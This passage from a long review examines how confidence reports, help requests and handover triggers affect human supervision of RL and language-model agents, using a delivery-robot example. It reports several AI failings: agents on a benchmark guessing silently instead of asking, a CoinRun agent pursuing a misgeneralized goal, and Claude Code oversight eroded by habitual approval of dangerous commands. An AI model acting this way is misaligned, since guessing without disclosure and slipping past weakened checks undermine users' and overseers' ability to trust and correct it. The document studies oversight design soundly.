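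Under-reliance is hard to count outside a simulation, because once the supervisor takes over, nobody sees whether the robot would have succeeded. In a simulation, the experimenter can find out by letting the robot finish a copy of the run. The counts also depend on how the experimenter defines success. If the definition includes deliveries where a forklift driver had to brake hard, the experimenter will record the supervisor's reliance as appropriate on runs that the depot manager would have wanted stopped.

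### Separating the report from the robot

As in the cleaner version of the Amidar study, an experimenter can give some people accurate reports, some random ones and some none. At the depot, a supervisor who takes over at 50% makes 25 mistakes with the real reports. If the experimenter shuffles the same reports among the runs, the supervisor takes control of 20 random runs and makes about 40 mistakes. With no reports, she might leave every run to the robot and make 33, so bad reports are worse than none for a supervisor who follows them. The gap between 25 and 40 measures how much the information helps someone who follows the reports. The gap between 25 and 33 is the one that matters to a manager deciding whether to install the display.

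The experimenter should also vary how well the robot drives, independently of the confidence it reports. Robots that drive well tend to report high confidence, so otherwise the experimenter couldn't tell whether people trusted the robot because of its reports or because they watched it succeed.

The same design would work for a language-model agent that expresses uncertainty in words. The experimenter would keep the agent's answers the same and add "I'm not sure" to answers that are likely to be wrong, to randomly chosen answers, or to none.

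### A robot that reports before it drives

Conlon and colleagues came close to this design in their experiment with labels from "very bad" to "very good". They recruited 155 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and could switch at any time between steering it and letting it drive itself. The robot drove itself using a planner rather than a learned policy. A crater ended the task in failure, and debris could knock a self-driving robot onto a neighbouring square. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the squares it had already explored.

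Everyone did some tasks without reports and some with them. The researchers randomly assigned each person either informed reports, based on the robot's simulations, or labels picked at random. They also randomly assigned each person a robot that either followed its plan or chose a random move half the time.

People had significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with no reports. The paper reports an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. However, its chi-squared statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15, so the effect may be smaller than reported.

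Those 904 observations are tasks, and each person did about eight of them. The test treats every task as independent, but someone who drives carelessly once will probably do so again. As a rough correction, if outcomes within a person's set of four tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the 904 tasks would carry as much information as about 476 independent ones, and the *p*-value would rise from below 0.0001 to about 0.005. The result would probably still hold, though with less certainty than the paper suggests.

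People also aborted more tasks when they saw reports, so some of the avoided failures were tasks they gave up. The payment rules encouraged this, because people started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every step they drove themselves. When the robot's chance of success was below 40%, aborting left people with more points on average than letting it drive. Aborting also left them with the same number of points as a safe crossing of 30 steps by hand. At the depot, aborting a run would avoid a crash but leave the parcel at the loading bay.

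The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire on how reliable and capable the robot seemed. Informed reports raised both scores slightly, but neither increase was significant, even in one-sided tests (*p* = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). Good driving had a much larger effect, raising the reliability score by 1.0 standard deviations and the capability score by 1.13. People filled in the questionnaire once per set of tasks, giving about 310 answers, but the test of driving had about 1,150 degrees of freedom, so the analysis apparently counted each answer once for every task in its set. An effect of a whole standard deviation among 155 people would be convincing anyway, but the repeated counting further weakens the evidence that the reports affected trust.

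To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of steps taken by the robot and by the person:

control proportion = (robot's steps − person's steps) / (robot's steps + person's steps)

If the robot takes 24 steps and the person 6, the result is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. People left significantly more of the driving to the robot after "good" or "very good" reports than after "bad" or "very bad" ones, but their self-reported trust hardly changed.

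People tended to follow the robot's confidence reports whether or not they were accurate, so a badly calibrated report can do harm. The control proportion measures only how much people relied on the robot. Six steps by hand count the same whether they took the robot safely past a crater or across an empty stretch where it needed no help.

The paper plots outcomes and trust for random reports but does not compare them statistically with those for informed reports, so its tests cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing any report. The "informed" reports may also have been wrong for the erratic robot. The paper describes simulations that followed the robot's plan, but the robot itself ignored the plan half the time. If so, its reports were too optimistic, and the experiment may have understated how much an accurate report helps.

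### Sending a truck or holding it back

The earlier experiment with the doughnut truck, which also followed a planner, made reliance easier to measure, because people could only send the truck or keep it at home. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, describe its scoring. They put the number of decisions at 30 per person, not the 40 in Israelsen and Ahmed's account. A successful delivery earned 1 point, a truck caught by the gang lost 1 point, and holding the truck back lost 0.25. Sending the truck was therefore the better choice if its chance of success, *p*, satisfied

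*p* − (1 − *p*) > −0.25

which means any chance above 37.5%.

The truck's abilities didn't depend on the reports, so people who saw the reports must have scored higher because they made better decisions about when to send the truck. But the score combines two kinds of mistake and weights them unequally. Sending a truck that got caught scored 0.75 points lower than holding it back, while holding back a truck that would have arrived scored 1.25 points lower than sending it. The reports might have helped people tell good deliveries from bad ones, or mainly encouraged hesitant people to send the truck more often. Counting each kind of mistake separately would show which explanation is right.

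Israelsen takes the small increase in trust as a sign that people's expectations matched the truck's real abilities on a difficult task, and that the reports did not inflate trust just by being there. That is possible, but trust could also have risen only slightly because the reports had little effect on it. To show that expectations matched abilities, the researchers would need to compare trust in good and bad trucks.

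Israelsen also describes a later study in the same line of work that used a physical robot, so people could see what happened when it succeeded or failed. This makes the test more realistic, since people may be more cautious with a machine they can see fail than with a dot on a map.

### Better self-assessment at the same accuracy

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, counted over-reliance and under-reliance separately. They used an image classifier, not an RL agent. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, took part in two rounds of eight. Each person worked with two versions of the classifier, both of which labelled 80% of the images correctly. One used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence. The other had an extra network trained to predict whether the label was correct,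 much like a success predictor for an RL agent.

For each image, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. The person saw the classifier's label and confidence only after this decision, and then rated their trust in the classifier.

| Result per 50 images, first round | Label probability | Learned self-assessment |
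|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Under-reliance | 9.37 | 4.10 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

By this count, people relied on the classifier appropriately for about 72% of images with the simple confidence measure and 87% with the learned one. The classifier made about ten errors in each session, and people caught roughly half of them with the simple measure and three-quarters with the learned one. The improvement in team accuracy almost exactly matches the fall in over-reliance, because each uncorrected error lowered team accuracy by 2 percentage points.

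Trust was about 34% higher with the learned self-assessment in the first round and 52% higher in the second, which used a different rule for requesting help. The researchers stress that they weren't trying to inflate trust. Measuring trust alone could not have supported that claim, but the fall in both kinds of mistake does.

The experiment is stronger evidence for well-timed requests for help than for confidence percentages, because people saw the percentage only after they had decided. People also had an unusual advantage in this task, since the researchers had hand-picked clear pictures of things like cats and ships, and a person who took over would nearly always be right. The depot supervisor might take over and still crash the robot.

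The sample was small, and the participants were familiar with AI and all worked for the company that developed the system. The paper discloses that its five authors, also employees, have a pending patent application for the technology. The result may still be right, but an independent group should repeat the study before anyone relies on a figure such as 34%.

Warmsley and colleagues modelled their study on one by Ingram and colleagues (2021), which found that showing an image classifier's confidence did not increase people's trust. Trust depended largely on the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the confidence figures did not raise trust because they were label probabilities, which are often high even when the label is wrong.

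Their own experiment supports part of this explanation, since people did better with learned self-assessment than with label probabilities. But every group received some confidence information, so the experiment can't show whether label probabilities are useless or just less useful. The two experiments also differed in other ways, notably that the requests for help in the later one adapted to how people behaved.

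### Uncertainty that people cannot check

People can judge whether to believe a confidence report only if they learn how the predictions turned out. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, analysed answers from 147 people who chose moves in nine still scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football penalty shoot-out. Participants first saw a plain prediction, such as the path a ghost would probably take. They then saw the same scene with uncertainty added, for instance as arrows of different thickness, and chose again. The researchers had made up the predictions but told participants that an AI system had produced them.

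About a third of the participants changed their choice in more than half of the scenes. Trust rose for 48% of people and fell for 52%, although the 52% probably includes people whose trust did not change. Of the 43 people with a negative attitude to AI, 58% reported more trust, compared with about 43% of the 104 with a positive attitude. The paper's summary emphasises the 58% figure.

Because the uncertainty was invented, these changes can't show whether people trusted the predictions to the right degree. The study also didn't measure whether people's second choices were better than their first. Some people may have changed their minds just because they looked at the scene again. Showing one group the plain prediction twice would have tested this.

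The comparison of visual styles has a similar problem, because each style appeared in only one game. People changed their choices most often with colour saturation in the football scenes (56%), followed by size in Pac-Man (24%) and transparency in Minesweeper (11%). The differences may have come from the games. A penalty shot, for example, has six targets to choose from, and it is easy to switch between two that look equally good.

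Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, used real classifiers of handwritten digits to compare 96 people who saw only accuracy figures with 100 who also saw a map of the images on which a classifier was certain or uncertain, with some examples. People who saw the maps put more trust in the less uncertain of two classifiers. However, the maps did not increase trust or satisfaction with the explanation compared with accuracy figures alone. The researchers also call an increase in mistrust statistically significant, but its *p*-value was 0.070.

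Newen and colleagues conclude that the map supports trust calibration. This goes too far, because an overconfident classifier would also have few uncertain points on its map. A careful viewer would check whether the images marked as uncertain were hard to read. Of the 85 people who explained their decision, 29 said they did something like this, while 36 said they went by the number of certain or uncertain points. In this experiment, both approaches led to the same classifier. A better test would include an overconfident classifier whose map shows few uncertain points. Similarly, a test at the depot should include a robot that reports 90% on every run and crashes on a third of them.

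In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK fifteen predictions each from a skin cancer classifier. Every prediction came with a cancer score, a map of the pixels that mattered most and a reliability score, which was low for images unlike the training data. In the introduction, the researchers showed some people no examples and others confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot. The researchers then compared people's ratings with the classifier's performance on the cases those people had seen.

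The introduction made little difference. The only consistent difference in case-by-case trust ratings was between the group that learned about the effect of small changes and the group that saw no examples, and even that appeared in only some of the analyses. People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the fifteen cases, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. A supervisor who never finds out whether the robot delivered its parcels would not learn when to trust it either.

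The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. For case-by-case trust, the set of cases explained on average 30.6% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction another 3.2%. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70 out of 100, whatever they see. People whose classifier was right in 9 of 15 cases (60%) would be off by 10 points, and those whose classifier was right in 11 (73%) by about 3. The set of cases would explain all the variation in calibration, although nobody had learned anything from it. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation, and the introduction added nearly as much, 5.4%.

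### Choosing the safer of two learned agents

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) studied RL agents that had to reach a goal in a simulated space without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes replaced their actions with harmful ones. Some agents had an added safety mechanism. Each of the 270 participants watched videos of the agents and saw one of three explanations: estimates of future reward and risk at dangerous moments, a graph summarising the agent's usual behaviour, or a graph that included the estimates.

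People then answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct answers, agents without protection | Correct answers, agents with protection | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph of behaviour | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The last column averages the results for three safety mechanisms. The graph seems to have helped more than the estimates, and adding estimates to the graph made little difference. The paper does not report significance tests for these comparisons, and each combination of explanation and mechanism had only 30 people. With one mechanism, for example, 25 of the 30 people chose the safer agent after seeing the plain graph and 21 of 30 after seeing the graph with estimates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The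 videos also showed an unprotected agent failing and a protected one succeeding, and no group watched them without an explanation, so the videos alone may have led some people to choose the safer agent.

The risk values in the graphs were rough estimates, with a normalised error of between 33% and 63% when compared with the agents' own values. They predict how much harm an action will lead to but don't show how sure the agent is of that prediction, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about confidence reports. It is also about choosing which agent to deploy, and a supervisor who has picked the safer robot still needs to know which runs to leave to it.

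### Rare failures and short experiments

If the robot succeeds on 97% of its runs, a person who watches eight runs has a 78% chance of never seeing it fail. Researchers can therefore learn little from a short experiment about how people supervise a very reliable agent. They avoid the problem by using agents that fail often, such as the HRL classifier, which was wrong on one image in five. People who see a failure every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, but a supervisor who has not seen a crash for a month may stop reading the reports and could miss the next low one.

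Studies need to give each participant more time with the agent to show whether people get better at using its uncertainty estimates or start to ignore them. Recruiting more participants only makes the averages more precise. The skin cancer study had 418 participants, but each of them saw only 15 predictions.

Most participants also had only one task. Warmsley and colleagues point out that autonomous machines are most useful when people can do other work and step in only when necessary, whereas their participants reviewed every decision. A supervisor with six other robots may rely on a report more heavily because she has no time to check it. But she might also take over more readily, because she has more at stake than someone who could lose a small bonus. These effects are opposed, so we can't tell from the experiments whether she would rely on the robot more or less than the participants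 did.

Conlon and colleagues note that their measure of reliance assumes a robot whose abilities stay the same, which is a problem when an RL agent keeps learning. If the depot's engineers retrain the robot every week, what the supervisor learned about it last week may mislead her now.

A depot could study these effects during normal work. For several months, it would record the robot's stated confidence, who was in control and the outcome of every run. It would also hide the confidence report on a random sample of low-risk runs for comparison. When the supervisor took over a run, engineers could replay it in a simulator to estimate how the robot would have done. This would take far longer than an online experiment, but it would test the reports on a supervisor who is busy, experienced and used to seeing the robot succeed.

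## Deciding when the agent should ask for help or hand over

A supervisor with six other robots to look after can't read every confidence report. The robot could instead work alone and call her when its risk of failure is high enough. The engineers then have to decide how high that risk must be and which signal should trigger the call.

### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose the outer path is closed, so every parcel has to go through the yard. A failed run costs the depot $100. If the supervisor takes over, her time costs $15 and she always delivers the parcel. These are the depot's own costs, separate from the rewards the robot trained on. The robot should hand over when

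chance of failure × cost of failure > cost of a takeover

With these costs, the agent should hand over when its chance of failure is above 15%, that is, when its confidence is below 85%. By coincidence, the yard and the outer path are also worth the same at an 85% success rate.

The rule needs calibrated confidence estimates. When the robot's estimate is 90%, its expected loss from carrying on is 0.1 × $100 = $10, which is less than $15, so it keeps control. But in the engineers' tests, only 80% of the runs with that estimate succeeded, so the average loss was $20 a run. Over all 100 test runs, following the robot's estimates would have cost $1,750, while having the supervisor drive every time would have cost $1,500.

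The threshold also depends on the supervisor. If she would prevent only half of the failures, the threshold doubles to 30%. If two robots call at once, one has to wait. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. At the depot, doing nothing is safe in the loading bay but not in the path of a forklift, so the robot should call before it enters the yard if it can.

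### Four signals from a learned policy

Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared four signals for a policy learned by RL in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*. Their simulated robot dog had to reach a tennis ball in a maze and avoid a trap. The rewards were much like the depot's, with +100 for the ball, −100 for the trap and −1 for any other step. The dog could be in 480 situations, one for each combination of square and heading, so a table could hold all the Q-values.

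The researchers trained a policy in each of 200 mazes but stopped training early, which left about 8% of the actions wrong. They called an action wrong if the robot would not reach the ball within 30 moves by following the policy from there. Whichever signal it used, the robot called for help in the 15% of situations where its confidence was lowest.

| Signal | What it measures | Wrong actions that triggered a call |
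|---|---|---|
| Count of examples | How often training visited the situation | Worst signal overall |
| Choice difficulty | Gap between the Q-values of the two best actions | 67.3% |
| Gaussian choice difficulty | The same gap, with a 90th-percentile estimate in place of each Q-value | 28.9% |
| Historical upper confidence bound | Distance between the current Q-value and the high end of its recent values | 82.7% |

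The visit count did badly because the agent visited the squares near the start most often during training, whether or not its policy was good there. Choice difficulty caused needless calls for help where two actions were equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

The best signal shows whether a Q-value has stopped changing. The program stores the last 20 values, averages random groups of three, and takes the 90th percentile of those averages as an upper bound. If the depot robot's last 20 values for the yard were all between 69 and 71, the bound would be close to the current value of 70 and the robot would count as confident. If the value had fallen steadily from 100 to 70, the bound would be about 92 and the robot would probably call for help. This is useful for a half-trained robot, but it wouldn't help on the first rainy day, because the yard's value would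 already have settled during dry crossings.

Even with the best signal, more than half of the robot's calls for help would be unnecessary if every situation came up equally often. The robot's action was wrong in about 39 of the 480 situations. The signal would flag 33 of these, along with 40 where the action was right. Crockett and colleagues give the signal an overall score of 94.4%, but a robot that never called for help would score about 96% by the same formula. This is because the score depends mainly on the robot carrying on when its action is right, which was the case in 92% of the situations.

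### Who decides on the handover

Seven people then supervised the robot while playing a memory card game on another screen. In one two-minute round, they decided when to take over. In the other, the robot beeped and waited for an instruction whenever the best of the four signals indicated low confidence.

The robot found 24.0 balls on average when it decided and 19.3 when people decided. People also matched more cards when the robot decided (19.1 compared with 16.9), though this difference was not significant. All seven participants said the round in which they decided took more mental effort.

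The likely reason is that watching the robot took attention away from the cards. Crockett and colleagues noticed that people who often checked on the robot made fewer matches, while people who concentrated on the game left the robot stuck for longer. They describe this as anecdotal, but it is still a plausible argument against a display that someone has to keep watching.

Seven people are too few to settle the question. The reported *t*-tests also have 13 degrees of freedom, but seven people doing two rounds each should give 6 or 12, depending on the test. No round had beeps at random moments, so it's unclear whether people benefited from the confidence signal or just from a reminder to look at the robot.

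### Asking after the mistake

Random requests for help were surprisingly hard to beat in experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an RL agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

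A second agent, trained on the new levels, stood in for a human expert. At each step, the first agent could choose its own action or ask the expert for one. The researchers tried five triggers based on the agent's action probabilities, such as asking when its most probable action had a low probability. All five did better than never asking. However, the agent mostly asked once it had reached the wall and found no coin, and rarely asked when it passed the coin.

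Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that measures how much an input differs from the training data. It worked better than the action probabilities, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the action probabilities and roughly matched the anomaly detector. The researchers suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, before the agent has passed the coin.

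To see how much better a trigger could be, they trained two more networks to decide when to ask for help, using the new levels with the expert available. Both did far better than the other methods. The network given the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

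The researchers suggest that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, because running right was always enough during training. If that is correct, no confidence measure computed from the network's internal features could have detected that the coin had moved. The depot robot could have the same problem if the drop-off point had always been beside the far wall. If someone then moved the drop-off point, the robot might drive past it with high confidence and call the supervisor only when it reached the wall.

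Plaut reports newer CoinRun experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple methods did best. One asks for help when the most probable action has a low probability, and the other asks at random with a fixed probability at each step. An ensemble and an anomaly detector did no better than choosing whole levels at random for the expert to play.

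Asking at random at each step works a bit like a time limit, because the longer the agent goes without finding the coin, the more likely it is to have asked. Plaut points out that this is good enough in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm. If the robot's wrong destination were the edge of a loading dock, asking after it got there would be too late.

### No trigger works everywhere

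Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Their score charges the agent for help. On each step that the expert controls, the agent receives

reward from the task − α × the expert's average reward per step

The setting α determines the penalty for each step the supervisor controls, from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (her average points per step). If she earns 90 points over 10 steps, her average is 9 points per step. At α = 0.5, each of her steps loses 4.5 points, so a run she controls throughout scores 45. At α = 1, it scores 0. The researchers averaged results over several values of α, so a method had to do well under both small and large penalties. A penalty per step suits a supervisor whose main burden is time at the controls, but it would underestimate the burden of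 many short interruptions.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random was again one of the stronger methods. Danesh and colleagues also used RL to train a network to decide when to ask, with access to the expert and the test tasks. This access would not be available before a real deployment, but the network showed how much the practical methods could improve. It did substantially better than the best of them in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers conclude that a threshold on a single confidence measure is often too simple a rule.

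They also propose a way to set the threshold before any expert is available. Engineers train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, then have the fully trained agent act as its expert. The depot's engineers could use last month's robot as the weaker agent and this month's as the expert, and compare their confidence signal with calling for help at random at the same rate. If the signal does no better, it isn't a good basis for deciding when to interrupt someone.

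Theory gives some support to asking for help in unfamiliar situations. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't find out which actions lead to permanent disaster without risking one. Plaut and his colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can avoid this problem under certain assumptions. Over time, the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero, and so does the average difference between its rewards and the mentor's. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are and that lessons carry over between similar ones. The CoinRun agent couldn't measure similarity accurately, because a level with a misplaced coin produced much the same internal features as an ordinary one.

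### Cues only when reliance looks wrong

The system could also monitor the person's behavior and step in only when they seem to rely on the agent too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada tested this in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, with 70 people using a drone simulator. Participants looked for potholes, either by inspecting the road themselves or by leaving it to the drone. When their choices suggested too much or too little trust, the system showed a simple cue prompting them to reconsider. The cues significantly improved trust calibration in both cases.

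At the depot, the screen might show a cue only when the supervisor lets the robot attempt a crossing with a 50% chance of success, or when she keeps taking over crossings the robot would almost certainly complete. This would take less of her attention than a percentage that changes all day.

But the system can judge the supervisor's reliance only by comparing it with an estimate of the robot's ability. On the first rainy day, the robot's estimate is still 90% when its real chance of success is 70%. If the supervisor sensibly takes over, the system will treat this as under-reliance and prompt her to give control back. These cues therefore need estimates at least as well calibrated as those for a constant display, because they appear when the person and the estimate disagree.

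### Training an agent to lower its uncertainty bar

An uncertainty display can also change what people try to achieve. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, in which 51 people trained an agent to play Tetris. The agent learned through TAMER, a method in which a person watches the agent and presses a key to reward or punish what it has just done. The agent learns to predict these rewards and chooses the move with the highest predicted reward.

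Some trainers saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, others saw a bar graph of its performance compared with earlier games, and a control group used the original TAMER interface. Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback, and the uncertainty graph produced the most feedback. The performance graph improved the agent's play, but agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty graph played worse than those in the control group.

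The uncertainty measure was based on data coverage, which is how much feedback the agent already had for similar situations. A careless key press could therefore lower the displayed uncertainty about as much as a careful one. In a follow-up simulation, Li and colleagues showed that trainers who focused on lowering the uncertainty could give poor feedback that did not help the agent.

An agent may still be right to show its uncertainty to the people who train it. The bar in the study was always on screen and gave people a number to lower. A robot that instead asked its supervisor a single question about an unfamiliar crossing would direct her attention to the same gap in its knowledge without giving her a score to improve, though the study did not test this.

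### Language-model agents that guess

An agent built on a language model can ask a question in the middle of a task and then carry on, which usually takes less human effort than handing over control. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI, tested whether such agents ask at the right time. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One task, for instance, was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, without a definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about the missing or unclear information.

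The table shows how four models from early 2026 performed on the database tasks. A task counts as passed if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
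| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models were silently overconfident, mostly filling the gaps with guesses and going ahead. Gemini found far more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps or passed more than 10% of the tasks.

The fall in passed tasks makes the models' judgement look worse than it was, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. A model with a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, would resolve all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure of how well the models noticed what was missing.

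Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions scores only 14.5%. Whether such a low score is fair depends on what answers and failed tasks cost. If an answer costs $1 and a failed task costs $100, it would be well worth spending $50 on 50 questions that resolved every gap. If each answer cost $5, the same questions would cost $250, more than the failed task.

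Agents also can't ask all their questions at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and could not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, so a confidence check before the run would have missed most of the problems. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RL, using a reward based on the combined score. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work.

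If nobody is available to answer, an agent can stop. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues in which 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment did not test a general reminder to be careful, which might have improved safety as much as the option to quit did.

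### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses real sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for passwords or other access (12%), so many of its stops had little to do with doubt about success. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Those interruptions may include cases where the agent should have asked and didn't.

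New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

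Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. The reasons for stopping also come from a language model's classification. To test the timing, researchers would need to let copies of the agent continue from the points where it asked and measure how often they failed.

### Approval by habit

All of these methods depend on the person thinking about the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people often don't. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

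In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This drop may be partly because testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50.

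If a supervisor approves requests out of habit, the robot should ask only when failure is more likely. Suppose the robot asks permission before each crossing, and reading the request costs $1 of the supervisor's time. If she stopped every crossing that was going to fail, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was above 1%. If she stopped only 17% of them, the chance of failure would have to be above about 6%, and if she stopped only 5%, it would have to be above 20%. A robot that asks too often may encourage this habit and so make its important requests less useful.

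Anthropic responded by replacing most requests for approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But the company was defending a change to its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the check blocked. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

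The remaining requests might work better if each covered a larger decision. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Plans may give people more to disagree with. Still, the depot could test this by having the robot ask the supervisor to approve its route plan once each morning, and call her during the day only about crossings the plan did not cover.

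## Protecting the agent against a wrong reward function

These requests for help wouldn't stop the robot from making forklift drivers brake hard, because its reward function doesn't count that as a failure. To guard against a mistake in the reward function, engineers have to make the robot uncertain about the reward. They must decide which other rewards the depot manager might have intended, how likely each one is, and how cautious the robot should be while it can't tell which is right.

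### Three candidate rewards

Suppose the depot's forklifts now stop during crossings, so the robot cannot crash in the yard, and a new gate shortens the outer path to 30 steps. Under the written reward, the yard returns 100 − 10 = 90 and the outer path returns 100 − 30 = 70.

The engineers list three rewards that the manager might have intended. Reward A is the one they wrote. Reward B adds a penalty for driving past the offices, which neither route does. Reward C adds a penalty of 150 points for driving over the yard's pedestrian walkway, which the robot does on every crossing, so under C the yard returns −60. The engineers give A and B a probability of 45% each and C 10%. The average return from the yard is then

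0.45 × 90 + 0.45 × 90 + 0.10 × (−60) = 75

The outer path returns 70 under all three rewards, so the better route depends on how the robot combines the candidates.

| Rule | Yard | Outer path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the candidates | 75 | 70 | Yard |
| Average over the worst half of the probability | 60 | 70 | Outer path |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 30 | 70 | Outer path |
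| Worst case | −60 | 70 | Outer path |

Very little caution would change the robot's choice. The standard deviation for the yard is 45, and subtracting an eighth of that from the yard's average would be enough. Even without this caution, the average favours the yard only while the probability of C is below 13.3%, and few engineers could say confidently whether that probability is 10% or 15%.

Now suppose nobody thought of the walkway, so reward C is not on the list. The yard returns 90 under both remaining rewards, and every rule in the table chooses it. The standard deviation is zero, so the robot would report no uncertainty about its reward. The choice of candidate rewards therefore matters more than the choice of rule.

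### Drawing a set around the written reward

Engineers can rarely list every plausible reward by hand. In reward-robust RL, they instead choose a way to measure the distance between two rewards and consider every reward within a certain distance of the written one. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

maximise over policies (minimum over rewards in the set (return))

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training procedure with two loops. The inner loop searches a set of possible reward functions for the one that is worst for the current policy, and the outer loop then improves the policy under that reward. The user chooses the size of the set. The same procedure covers RL with safety limits, such as no more than one hard-braking incident per hundred runs. Here the inner loop sets the penalty for incidents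 and raises it whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

A set defined by distance limits how wrong the reward might be but doesn't specify where it is wrong. Suppose the set allows a deduction of 150 points from either the yard or the outer path, fixed before the robot chooses a route. Always taking the yard has a worst case of 90 − 150 = −60, and always taking the outer path has a worst case of 70 − 150 = −80. Choosing at random with equal probability averages 80 points before the deduction and loses an average of 75 to it, which leaves 5, so the most robust policy is to choose by coin toss.

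This is a simple case of a known result, that the entropy bonus many agents receive for acting unpredictably is mathematically equivalent to preparing for the worst reward in a particular set. But a robot that chooses by coin toss still drives over the walkway on half its runs. The coin toss protects it against a deduction that could fall anywhere, but helps little if the real problem is in one place that people know about and haven't told the robot about.

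### Leaving out rewards that change nothing

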